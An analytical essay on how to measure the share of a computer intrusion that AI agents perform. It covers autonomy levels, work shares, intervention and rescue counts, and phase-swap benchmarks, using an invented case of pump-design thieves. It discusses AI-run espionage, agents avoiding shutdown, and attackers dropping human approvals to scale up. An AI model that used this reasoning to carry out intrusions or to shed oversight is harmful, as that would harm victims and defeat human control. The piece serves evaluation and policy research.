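# Measuring how much of a computer intrusion an AI agent can carry out, and how much is left to people

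## Intrusions, their phases and who carries them out

A computer intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network, together with what the intruder does there to reach a goal, such as stealing data, spying over a long period or breaking something. Security firms also imitate intrusions in penetration tests, in which a client pays a team to attack the client's own network and report the weaknesses. The person who directs either kind of operation is called the operator. AI systems now do some of the work in both, and researchers, governments and AI companies are trying to measure how much.

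Automated attacks are older than AI agents. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), a Lockheed Martin paper first published in 2011, describes how early threats to networks came from self-copying programs, a danger that anti-virus software greatly reduced. The paper focuses on trained teams of intruders that pursued the same organisations for years, with a person at the keyboard once a channel into the network was open. Unlike a self-copying program, which repeats what its author wrote into it, an AI agent can read an unexpected result and try something else, so it can in principle take over work that used to need that person.

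### One intrusion in six phases

A phase is a stage of an intrusion with its own goal, and publications divide intrusions into phases differently. Hutchins and colleagues use seven phases. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, lists fifteen goals. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI systems in simulated company networks, uses four stages: reconnaissance, entry through a web application, expansion inside the network, and reporting. Six phases are enough to follow an invented case in which four people who sell industrial secrets have a buyer for the design of a new marine pump.

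The group first chooses a target that holds the design and looks within reach. A skilled person spends this phase comparing candidates and judging the risks, and here picks a manufacturer with 400 employees. In reconnaissance, the group gathers the information it needs to plan the intrusion. Most of the hours go on reading what the firm and its staff have made public and working out which of its systems face the internet. Initial access gives the group a foothold inside the network, in this case an office computer with nothing of value on it. The expert's effort goes into finding a weakness that works against this firm and preparing the means to use it. In lateral movement, the intruder gets from that computer to the machines that matter. The slow part is making sense of an unfamiliar network from the inside while gaining wider permissions and avoiding alarms. In data extraction, a person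 has to tell the design files from thousands of others and remove them unnoticed. In the reporting phase, the group turns what it took into something usable, and the time goes on sorting the files, checking them against the buyer's order and writing an account of them. A penetration tester would instead write up the weaknesses for the client.

In real intrusions, the order of an attacker's steps changes with the target and with the attacker's skill and resources, as O'Reilly's *The Adversary’s Modus Operandi* points out. In the pump case, the group would probably do a little more reconnaissance each time it reached a new machine.

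According to Hutchins and colleagues, any intruder must get through every phase, so blocking any one of them stops the whole operation. They meant this as encouragement for defenders, but it also affects any attempt to measure an AI's contribution. Suppose an agent succeeds 95 per cent of the time at each of five phases and 20 per cent of the time at a sixth, lateral movement, and that success in one phase does not affect success in the next. The agent then completes the whole intrusion 0.95⁵ × 0.20, or about 15 per cent, of the time. If a person does the lateral movement and never fails at it, the figure rises to 77 per cent, so most of the successes depend on a human doing one phase of the six.

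The phases also take very different amounts of expert time. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) asked ten of Google's offensive-security specialists about thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The specialists estimated how many days a colleague of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI tools. The study used the seven phases of the Lockheed Martin paper. Weaponization, the preparation of the tool that gets the intruder in, took 36 per cent of the effort on average, and reconnaissance took 19 per cent. The final phase, which includes the theft itself, took 18 per cent, or 11 per cent without SolarWinds. Installing a lasting foothold took about 3 per cent. These figures are the judgements of one or two experts per attack,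 and the researchers chose the attacks for their exceptional impact. A theft from a pump manufacturer would probably need much less preparation. Still, the estimates give some idea of which phases an AI would have to do well to save an expert's time.

### Agents, scaffolding and chatbots

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and links its steps together. An agent is a model and its scaffolding run in a loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffolding carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next action. In tests by Rodriguez and colleagues, a controller program gave the model a description of the task, ran each command the model produced, and fed the output back. The cycle ended when the model solved the task or had used thirty commands.

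Because scaffolding affects performance so much, a score reflects the combination of model and scaffolding, and only loosely the model. Liu and colleagues therefore report results for pairs, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Codex, the company's coding agent. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, notes that outside testers reportedly used scaffolding to draw stronger cyber skills out of some models than pre-release testing had measured.

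With a chatbot, a person still has to run the commands. The operator in the pump case would describe what is on the screen, read the advice, decide whether to trust it, type the command and copy the output back. That takes enough skill to notice bad advice, and the work stops whenever the operator does. With an agent, the scaffolding sends commands straight to the machine. A person may still choose the goal, approve the next move at certain moments (decision points) or correct the agent when it gets stuck (an intervention), or may do nothing after the start. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review for American policymakers, describes this as a move from passive tools that support human decisions to systems that carry out multi-step tasks and adapt as conditions change. The same model can be used in either way, so knowing that an intruder "used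 AI" is not enough to establish who ran the commands.

### Capability, autonomy and uplift

Public claims about AI and hacking often confuse capability, autonomy and uplift. Capability is whether the AI can carry out a phase of an intrusion, even with hints and many attempts. Autonomy is whether it does so without a person, and researchers express it as a level, a share of the work or a number of human interventions. Uplift is how much more successful or faster people are with AI help than similar people without it.

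Liu and colleagues' results show the gap between capability and autonomy. They prepared each task at three levels of information. At the lowest, the agent receives only the target's address, and at the highest it also learns the location and type of the weaknesses, as it might from a knowledgeable colleague. GPT-5.5 with Codex, the best of six systems, solved 16.1 per cent of the web tasks in the main comparison and 33.0 per cent with more concrete hints. For tasks inside a network, the figures were 31.7 and 46.3 per cent. The higher figures are a better guide to what the system can do with a competent partner, and the lower ones to the threat of unattended attacks.

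Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, unlike the other two. Bengio and colleagues describe uplift studies as systematic comparisons between people with access to an AI system and a baseline, such as people with only the internet. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and at greater scale. (Their "capability" refers to the attackers' skill and has little to do with the first of the three questions.) Their tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since superseded, led them to expect gains mainly in speed and scale.

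A chatbot has no autonomy in this sense, but it may help a novice complete a phase he could not have managed alone. An agent may complete the same phase unattended and still be of no use to an expert who does it as quickly and more reliably. So a large uplift in a trial is not evidence that the AI could have acted alone, and an autonomous success in a laboratory does not by itself show that criminals would gain much.

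### Why the division of labour matters

Skilled intruders are scarce. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of the National Academies review, told ASU News that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker (*AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues call human involvement a bottleneck and say that removing it could let attackers operate at much greater scale.

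If the four people in the pump case have 600 working hours a month between them and an intrusion takes 200 hours of skilled work, they can carry out three a month. In general, the number is H / (h × (1 − s)), where H is the hours available, h is the hours one intrusion needs and s is the fraction of those hours that the AI takes over. Raising s from 0 to 0.5 doubles the group's output to six intrusions a month, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 also doubles the output, from fifteen to thirty. When s is high, a small error in measuring it therefore causes a large error in the estimated number of intrusions.

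The formula assumes that hours are the only limit and that any member of the group can do the remaining work. Either assumption may be wrong. If the last tenth of the work consists of decisions that only one of the four can make, that person's time limits how much the group can do, even if the other three have time to spare. The group also needs buyers, money and targets with weak defences.

Bengio and colleagues found that in early 2026, AI wrote code and identified targets, while people gave strategic direction, broke large operations into manageable pieces and stepped in when the AI made mistakes. People were needed because, over long sequences of steps, the agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and could not always recover from simple errors without help. The June 2026 National Academies review predicts that attackers' work will be easier to speed up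 than defenders' work, because defence depends on coordination across teams and on careful changes to systems that must keep running.

### Where researchers can watch an AI attack

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) separates static from execution-based benchmarks. Static benchmarks test knowledge, such as whether a model can classify a weakness. Execution-based benchmarks have the AI interact with code or running systems, and only these give direct evidence about who could carry out a phase.

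The most common test of this second kind is the capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which the solver looks for a hidden string, the flag, that proves the break-in worked. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the test networks of the British government's AI Security Institute, Ghanem (2025) notes that a computer can grade the answers and that the many human contestants in public challenges provide a baseline. The main flaw, according to Ghanem, is that contestants also publish their solutions, so a model's training data may include the answers. Rodriguez and colleagues avoided this problem by using fifty challenges that their supplier had never made public.

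Results on such challenges depend heavily on how hard they are. Bengio and colleagues mention a system that placed in the top 3 per cent of a 2025 contest for high-school students but solved no challenges in a professional one. Scores have since risen quickly. UK AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

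Even so, UK AISI cautions that an expert-level challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises, tests such steps together. The institute's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Ranges can also include features that Ghanem found missing from ordinary challenges, such as realistic network layouts and defensive software.

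Liu and colleagues built eight ranges with 156 internal machines, some with decoys and active defences. The AI systems often failed when a task needed several linked steps, set off decoys, and did well on one run and badly on the next. The June 2026 paper concludes that they could not yet reliably carry out an attack from start to finish. It scores entry and expansion separately, so neither headline figure is a success rate for a complete intrusion.

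The National Academies review found no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI performs offensive tasks, and the division of work between people and AI has to be pieced together from five kinds of evidence. Benchmarks consist of fixed tasks, and in some of them a person carries out a single phase or the agent receives an expert's answer for it. Randomised trials compare people with and without AI help, which makes them the most direct measure of uplift. In competitions, assisted teams and autonomous agents face the same challenges. Ranges test whether an agent can join the phases together without human help. Reports of real intrusions involve actual victims and defences, but they depend on the traces that investigators or AI companies happened to see. The best-known figure comes from one such report, in which an AI developer stated in November 2025 that an intruder had automated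 80 to 90 per cent of the effort, with people stepping in only at critical decision points.

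## Stating autonomy as a level, a share or a count of interventions

The statement that an intruder automated 80 to 90 per cent of the effort expresses autonomy as a share of the work. Other researchers rate a system on a numbered scale, or count how often a person had to step in while it ran. The same operation can look almost fully automatic by one measure and mostly human by another.

### Levels that describe what the AI does

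Numbered scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which grades the risks of agents that companies build for themselves, traces them to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed for remote-controlled undersea work. The most familiar scale now is probably SAE J3016, which sorts cars by how much of the driving they can do, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (all, in all conditions).

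Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, adapted the driving scale to security tools. He is a roboticist at Alias Robotics, a company that makes such tools, and he thinks the security industry sells automated products as autonomous ones. He defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks without a person, like a factory robot that repeats the same weld. In his definition, an autonomous system has to perceive its surroundings, reason about what it does not know and adapt to situations that its designers never programmed. A traditional vulnerability scanner, which checks a website for known flaws on a list, is therefore only automated, even if nobody touches it while it runs. So are the self-copying programs of earlier decades. Shares and intervention counts usually measure only the absence of a person, which is not enough for autonomy in his sense.

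His six levels, with the examples he gave in June 2025, are these:

| Level | What the software does | What is left to people | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No tools | Nothing | Everything | Impossible in practice, since even a text editor is a tool |
| 1. Manual tools | Carries out single commands | Every decision | Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testers |
| 2. LLM-assisted | Suggests strategies and writes code | Carrying out every action | PentestGPT |
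| 3. Semi-automated | Runs complete attack sequences in well-defined scenarios | Unusual cases, checking results, choosing remedies | AutoPT, VulnBot |
| 4. Cybersecurity AIs | Aims to cover a whole security assessment | Oversight, with as little intervention as possible | CAI, his own company's system |
| 5. Autonomous | Handles all tasks in all conditions | Nothing | None exists |

Mayoral-Vilches placed the most advanced tools of that time at levels 3 and 4. His main case was XBOW, an AI penetration tester that had reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who report security flaws. XBOW's makers called it fully autonomous and said it needed no human input, but acknowledged that their security team had reviewed its reports before submitting them. For Mayoral-Vilches, a tool can't be level 5 if a person can veto its work at any point, even if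 the review happens later and the AI never waits for it.

That rule suits a company deciding how closely to supervise a product, but it is less useful for judging a threat. XBOW's team said it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. Mayoral-Vilches argues that the review also guarded against false findings, and it probably did. But a criminal group doesn't have to follow such a policy, and if its agent produces some false findings, it can have the agent try them all to see which work. A person's presence shows only that somebody wanted a check, whether or not the AI needed one.

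The boundaries between the levels are also unclear. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system that requires human clicks can be at most level 3, yet he puts CAI, which has a human supervisor, at level 4. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025), an educational guide to the same system, treats the AI as a tool at levels 0 to 2, a partner at levels 2 to 4 and an agent at levels 4 to 5. Because these ranges overlap, a level 4 system may leave the final decision to a person or only have a person watching. The guide gives CAI as an example of the second kind, four months after Mayoral-Vilches had described it as "semi-autonomous" in practice.

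A larger problem for measuring intrusions is the order in which tasks pass from people to the AI as the levels rise. In Mayoral-Vilches's table, the AI can plan from level 2, scan and exploit from level 3, and mitigate (propose or apply remedies) from level 4. In the operations that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, people kept the strategic direction and the AI took over much of the hands-on work, which is nearly the reverse. No row of the table fits a group that plans for itself and leaves the execution to an agent. The table also leaves out lateral movement and data extraction, and it includes mitigation, which is a defender's task.

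### Levels that describe what the person does

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role of the user. At level 1 the user is an operator, who makes the plans and calls on the agent for help. (The operator of an intrusion, by contrast, could hold any of the five roles.) At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3 the user is a consultant, whom the agent asks for advice and preferences while it leads the work. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent contacts only when it cannot get past an obstacle, lacks a password or wants permission for an action with serious consequences. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but cannot otherwise influence it.

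Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action, while a weak one can run unattended on simple tasks. An observed level of autonomy is therefore evidence of how somebody set up the agent, and is only a lower bound on what the agent could do with more freedom.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to measure how much help an agent needs. Testers set a success threshold and run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches the threshold, it is a level 5 agent. If not, a standby user provides the kind of help that belongs to level 4, such as approving or rejecting actions, and the agent tries again. The help increases each round until the agent reaches the threshold, and the log of what the user did determines the level. The result is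 the least human involvement with which the agent still succeeds. Feng and colleagues report no test results for the method. They warn that it could be expensive, because a level 1 agent needs five rounds, and suggest starting at the level where testers expect the agent to end up.

Suppose testers applied this method to lateral movement, and an agent succeeded in two of ten attempts alone, three of ten with approvals and seven of ten with a consultant. The same agent would be level 3 with T at 60 per cent and level 4 with T at 25 per cent. An attacker who can try hundreds of networks may accept a low threshold, while a spy with one chance at one target needs a high one. The standby user's skill also matters, since an expert's advice may raise the agent's success rate above T when a novice's would not. The method measures what the agent can do with a given amount of help, so it does not separate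 autonomy from capability as cleanly as their definition does.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, uses a single threshold instead of a series of levels. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, defines such an agent as one that can conduct multi-stage campaigns from start to finish without meaningful human direction, at a level comparable to today's top criminal hacking groups or state-affiliated intruders. The definition requires skill as well as independence, so an agent that can break into only poorly defended networks does not meet it, even if it works unaided. The paper also considers work outside the six phases of the pump case, such as setting up the agent's own infrastructure and avoiding shutdown. An agent might carry out all six phases and still depend on somebody to rent and pay for its servers.

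The same level number can mean different things on different scales. In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found scales based on the tasks an AI performs, on the AI's role towards the user and on the user's role towards the AI. At level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues, the AI is a consultant that answers when called on, while at level 3 of the scale by Feng and colleagues, the person is the consultant. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has only four levels, from a system that recommends actions to one that acts without human involvement. The two middle levels are a system that waits for approval and one that goes ahead unless somebody stops it. This difference matters a lot to an intruder, because an agent of the second kind keeps working while the operator sleeps.

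### One level for a whole intrusion

Any of these scales can be used to give a whole operation a single number, but in an intrusion that number doesn't show which stages depend on people. Suppose the pump thieves choose the target themselves with occasional help from a chatbot (level 1 on the scale of Feng and colleagues). An agent does the reconnaissance unattended (5) and asks for permission before entering the network (4). A skilled member of the group works alongside the agent on lateral movement (2). The agent then asks which files the buyer wants during extraction (3) and writes the report alone (5). The average is 3.3, but only data extraction took place at level 3. A rival group that worked at level 3 throughout would have nearly the same average and would never need anyone to do hands-on work, whereas the pump thieves cannot work without their specialist in lateral movement.

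Rating the operation by its lowest level instead would make it a 1, because people chose the target. Almost any crime with a human motive would then be a 1, even if an agent did everything after that choice. Rating by the highest level would make the operation a 5, as it would any intrusion that began with an unattended scan. Listing the level for each phase avoids these problems and takes only one line.

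The difference between completing single phases and completing a whole operation also matters for claims about what is technically possible. The position paper *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argued that specialised AI tools could already complete every phase except the final one independently or nearly so, and that the remaining challenge was to join the tools together. Even if it was right about the single phases in June 2025, that would not make a whole intrusion autonomous, because somebody has to carry the results of one phase into the next and notice when they are wrong. A year later, Liu and colleagues found that AI systems often failed at such linked steps in simulated company networks.

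### Shares of the work

An autonomy share is more precise than a level, at least in form:

autonomy share = units of work done by the AI ÷ all units of work

The difficulty is choosing the unit. Suppose the pump thieves take on a second, smaller job that would take skilled people 100 hours without AI. An agent issues nearly all the commands and finishes reconnaissance and reporting alone. In the other four phases, a person chooses, approves or corrects something. The job involves five decisions with serious consequences: which company to rob, when to go in, which machines to move to, which files to take and when to leave. The agent decides only which machines to move to.

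| Unit | Done by the AI | Total | Autonomy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 980 | 1,000 | 98% |
| Hours of skilled work | 85 | 100 | 85% |
| Phases finished without a person | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Consequential decisions | 1 | 5 | 20% |

All four shares are correct. A security company with a product to sell might quote the first, and a sceptic the last.

An agent can raise its share of commands without making progress. If it gets stuck and issues another 1,000 useless commands, its share rises to 99 per cent. A skilled person who does in one command what takes the agent fifty gets a smaller share for the same work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, met a version of this problem in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled single tool calls. The company noted that work with many small steps is overrepresented in the sample. It can also be unclear whose work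 a command is. If an agent starts an ordinary scanner that sends 800 requests, a careless count credits the AI with 801 actions, although 800 of them are plain automation by Mayoral-Vilches's distinction.

The total can also be wrong, because an AI company sees only the commands that pass through its own service. If the thieves typed another 200 on a separate computer, the true share in the example would be 980 out of 1,200, or 82 per cent, but the company's logs would still show 98 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its own data, where an agent that looks autonomous may have a human reviewer at a later stage whom the company cannot observe.

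Hours of skilled work are a better measure of what the AI saves its users. They are the hours a skilled person would have needed, however long the AI took, so useless commands add nothing. But someone has to estimate those hours, and the estimate may be too generous. Suppose 50 of the 85 hours credited to the AI are for reading every document on a file server, when a skilled thief would have opened only a few dozen. Without those 50 hours, the AI did 35 hours of work out of 50, and its share falls from 85 to 70 per cent. The developer described the AI's part in the 2025 espionage campaign as a share of the effort, which is probably closest to this unit, provided that "effort" meant labour and not activity.

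A share of phases counts only the phases an agent finishes without a person, so the agent gets no credit for a phase in which it did 99 per cent of the work and a person approved one step. This makes the share the strictest of the four units for an agent that needs a little help in every phase. It is also easy to manipulate, because there is no agreed number of phases. Splitting reconnaissance into three phases (people, machines and weaknesses, say) raises the agent's score from two out of six to four out of eight, or 50 per cent. Counting phases "done mainly by the AI" instead of those "finished without a person" could raise the original score to five out of six.

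Counting decisions comes closest to showing who was in charge. Decisions are also the hardest to count, because two analysts reading the same logs may disagree about which moments were decisions and who made them. In the example, the table credits people with four of the five decisions. People chose the company before the agent started, but the agent suggested the other three moves and a person approved each within seconds. If approving a suggestion does not count as deciding, the agent made four of the five decisions, and its share rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

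The largest attempt to count decisions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), concerns ordinary programming. It analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. The model separated planning decisions (what to do, and when it is done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and about 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

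On average, the AI made roughly 30 per cent of planning decisions and 80 per cent of execution decisions. A combined figure would depend on how finely the analyst divided the work. Ten decisions of each kind would put the AI's share at 55 per cent, while five planning and 45 execution decisions would put it at 75 per cent. The study relies on a model's reading of the transcripts and covers interactive sessions with one company's product, so its numbers do not transfer to intrusions. The method might transfer if investigators had complete logs of an intrusion and published their list of decisions.

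People tend to drop the unit when they repeat a share. Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, wrote that Chinese actors in the 2025 campaign automated "eighty to ninety percent of the operation". An operation has no natural unit, so a reader cannot tell whether the figure refers to commands typed or decisions made. The two shares can differ widely, as in the invented job, where people typed 2 per cent of the commands and made 80 per cent of the decisions.

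### Counting interventions

An intervention is any human input after the start, and counting interventions doesn't require estimating anyone's hours. Lassiter and Bent list two formulas. One averages, over all tasks, a value that records human intervention in each, and the other divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps the agent took. Suppose an agent runs ten operations of 1,000 steps each. The rate per step is one in a thousand whether every operation needs one intervention or nine run unaided and the tenth needs ten. An attacker would much prefer the second pattern, since he could abandon the difficult operation and keep the nine that ran by themselves.

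Definitions of an intervention vary. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), a design for agents in business software, defines the human intervention rate as the percentage of trials that require any human action beyond the first request. This rate combines approvals, choices between ambiguous options and manual corrections. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) defines an intervention much more narrowly, as an unbroken stretch in which the person is in control and taking actions, so someone who only clicks "approve" would probably not be counted. It also measures intensity, the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, and the handback rate, how often the agent resumes work after an intervention.

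Suppose people intervened nine times in the thieves' second job, with seven approvals, one hint and one takeover during lateral movement, in which a specialist typed 20 commands before letting the agent continue. All nine count as interventions under the broad definition, but only the takeover counts under the narrow one. Its intensity was 20 commands to the agent's 980, or 2 per cent, and handback was full. None of these figures shows that the operation would have ended without the specialist.

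Autonomy can also be expressed as the time an agent runs before it stops. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the median run lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

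Anthropic calls this length of time an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A model looks less autonomous if it finishes the same work sooner, either because it is faster or because it divides the work among several helpers running at once. Users' habits also matter. People new to Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent. They had stopped checking every step and intervened when something looked wrong. Few approvals and several interruptions in an intruder's logs could likewise come from a practised operator rather than a weak agent.

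### Approvals and rescues

The takeover example suggests asking what would have happened without each intervention. If the agent proposed the right move and the operator approved it, the operation would have gone the same way without the approval. If the agent was stuck, the operation would have failed without the intervention, and I would call only this kind of intervention a rescue.

 HAS-Bench gives a way to measure this.

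*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, measures how much people did separately from how much their help mattered. Its intervention rate is the share of steps that people contributed. Its rescue rate is the share of tasks the agent failed alone that succeeded with a person's help. If an agent fails six tasks out of ten alone and three of those succeed with help, the rescue rate is 50 per cent, however many steps the help took. For the thieves' second job, the intervention rate would be very low, and a rerun without the specialist would show how much depended on those few steps. Investigators of a real intrusion cannot rerun it, so they have to infer from the logs whether the agent was stuck.

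Human approvals took little time in one setting where researchers measured them. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes an AI research assistant whose safety filter passes doubtful cases to human reviewers. On a test of 828 examples, the filter referred 45 to 94 cases to them, depending on the model. The reviewers needed about 53 seconds to assess a reference and 57 for a full report, and they disagreed with the filter only once or twice per run. Even the longest run therefore took less than an hour and a half of their time. Approving a move inside a victim's network is riskier than checking a web page, so a careful operator would presumably take longer.

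Developers' safety thresholds often depend on whether a model can complete a task autonomously, so an agent that stops for permission may fall below them. Feng and colleagues argue that such an agent is about as dangerous as one that never asks if a user can get it to continue with a simple approval. They also worry that a bored user may rubber-stamp whatever appears. An operation with fifty recorded approvals may therefore have involved no human judgement.

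Approvals should still be recorded, since an operator who refuses one bad move in fifty may have saved the operation from discovery. *DelegateEval* (2026), a scheme for evaluating agents that deal with outsiders on somebody's behalf, treats spot checks, expert reviews, approvals and takeovers as different interventions that do not form a ranking. Results after a takeover have to stay in the record, along with the time they took. For an intrusion, that would mean reporting the seven approvals, the hint and the takeover separately, with the minutes each one took and the skill it needed.

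### The limit that remaining human work puts on scale

Of the four shares in the invented job, only the share of hours can be used directly to work out how many intrusions a group can run. People still have to supply 15 of the original 100 hours, so each of them can take part in at most 100 ÷ 15, or about 6.7, times as many operations as before. With 600 working hours a month between them, the four thieves could go from six such jobs to forty. A faster agent would not raise this limit, because the 15 hours would remain. The same formula gives meaningless results for the other shares. The 98 per cent share of commands would imply fifty times as many operations, and the 20 per cent share of decisions only 1.25 times as many.

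A tally of the hours people still work can easily leave some out. Somebody has to read the agent's reports, a task that did not exist before the agent. If that takes five hours per job, people spend 20 hours on it and the factor drops to 5. People also have to build and adjust the scaffolding. Mayoral-Vilches points out that XBOW's results followed months of tuning by its makers. An intervention count starts when the agent does, so it misses all of this preparation. Two hundred hours of preparation add five hours per job when spread over forty jobs, but 100 hours per job when spread over two.

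The gain also shrinks if only one member can do the remaining work. If the specialist in lateral movement, who works 150 hours a month, must do all 15 hours, the group goes from six jobs a month to ten instead of forty.

The amount of work an agent does per instruction also depends on who is directing it. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, a typical instruction from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. At those rates, 980 actions would take a novice nearly 200 instructions and an expert about 80. The study covered programming, rated expertise from the transcripts, and cannot prove that expertise caused the difference. Still, it suggests that the 15 hours in the example depend on the operator, and that a less skilled one might need 30 hours, which would reduce the gain to a factor of 3.3.

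Success rates matter as much as hours. If the thieves succeed in half of the intrusions they carry out by hand and a quarter of those they leave mostly to the agent, then forty attempts with the agent bring ten successes, 3.3 times as many as the three from the original six. Several agents may also need a decision from the operator in the same hour, so some have to wait. During the wait, an agent can lose its foothold if the victim repairs the weakness or notices the intruder.

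Some of the assumptions understate the attacker's gain. The factor of 6.7 is a maximum only if all 15 hours are necessary, and people often supervise more than they need to. Anthropic concluded from its data on Claude Code that users give the agent less freedom than it could handle. Thieves who dropped the approvals and kept only the rescues might cut the 15 hours to five and run twenty times as many operations as they could by hand, with more failures and a greater risk of getting caught. A group that steals from many small companies may accept that because it loses little when an attempt fails. An intelligence service that has spent a year getting close to one ministry probably would not, and would keep people at the decision points even when the agent could manage without them.

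## Benchmarks that give single phases to a person or an expert's answer

Researchers can rerun a laboratory attack, unlike a real intrusion, and change which phases the AI carries out. A person or a prepared answer supplies the other phases, and the researchers compare the results. These tests have several names, including milestone evaluation and human-in-the-loop testing, and "phase substitution" is a convenient name for all of them.

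### Swapping one phase at a time

Testers first list the phases and define each one's input and required output. For example, reconnaissance takes a company's name and produces a list of its internet-facing systems. An expert then attacks the test network and records a correct output for every phase. The testers can then run the AI on one phase at a time, giving it the expert's output from the previous phase so that earlier mistakes don't affect the result. Finally, they run the AI through all the phases, giving it only its own outputs from earlier phases. If it does much worse than expected from its single-phase results, it is probably carrying errors from one phase to the next or losing information between them.

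Suppose a laboratory builds a copy of the pump manufacturer's network and tests reconnaissance, lateral movement and data extraction, starting each phase from correct inputs. Skilled people succeed at the three phases with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and the AI with probabilities 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95. The last column of the table shows the product of the three probabilities, again assuming that success in one phase does not affect the chance of success in the next.

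| Who does the work | Reconnaissance | Lateral movement | Data extraction | All three phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.648 |
| AI only | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.342 |
| AI, with a person on reconnaissance | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.342 |
| AI, with a person on lateral movement | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.684 |
| AI, with a person on data extraction | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.324 |

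The success rate stays the same when a person takes over reconnaissance and falls slightly when a person takes over data extraction. It doubles when a person takes over lateral movement, and that mixed team does better than people working alone. In that team the AI carries out two of the three phases, an autonomy share of 67 per cent, but half of the team's successes depend on the person.

Swapping one phase at a time can mislead when the AI is weak at two of them. Suppose instead that people succeed at every phase with probability 0.9, and the AI succeeds at reconnaissance with probability 0.9 and at each of the other two phases with probability 0.1. Alone, the AI completes the attack 0.9 per cent of the time. Putting a person on either weak phase raises that to 8 per cent, which still looks harmless, but putting people on both raises it to 73 per cent. A new model that matched people at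 both phases would therefore jump from about 1 to 73 per cent, and the single swaps would have given little warning of it.

The multiplication also assumes that whoever does the next phase receives everything learned in the previous one. A person who has spent a day inside the pump maker's network may have noticed that an administrator logs on every evening, but may not think to write it down. If the AI then succeeds at data extraction with probability 0.6 instead of 0.95, the mixed team completes the attack 43 per cent of the time, and the person's help appears to add 9 percentage points instead of 34. Testers can detect this loss only by running the mixed team through the whole attack and comparing the result with the product of the phase probabilities. Testing an AI on an expert's inputs can also make it look weaker than it is, because an AI that did its own reconnaissance may still have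 details in its working memory that the expert's summary leaves out.

Average success rates can also mislead. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on one task, which comes up in three cases out of four, and 80 per cent of the time on another. Its average is 35 per cent, although it succeeds at that rate on neither task. If some networks are hard in every phase, multiplying the averages for each phase gives the wrong overall success rate. Suppose an AI succeeds at each of two phases 90 per cent of the time on easy networks and 10 per cent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Both phases average 50 per cent, so the product is 25 per cent, but the AI completes both phases 41 per cent of the time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes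 the extreme case, in which one hidden factor decides every attempt in a campaign. Two steps that each succeed half the time then succeed together half the time, twice as often as multiplication predicts. Differences between networks favour attackers, who can look for the easy ones.

### What fills the gap

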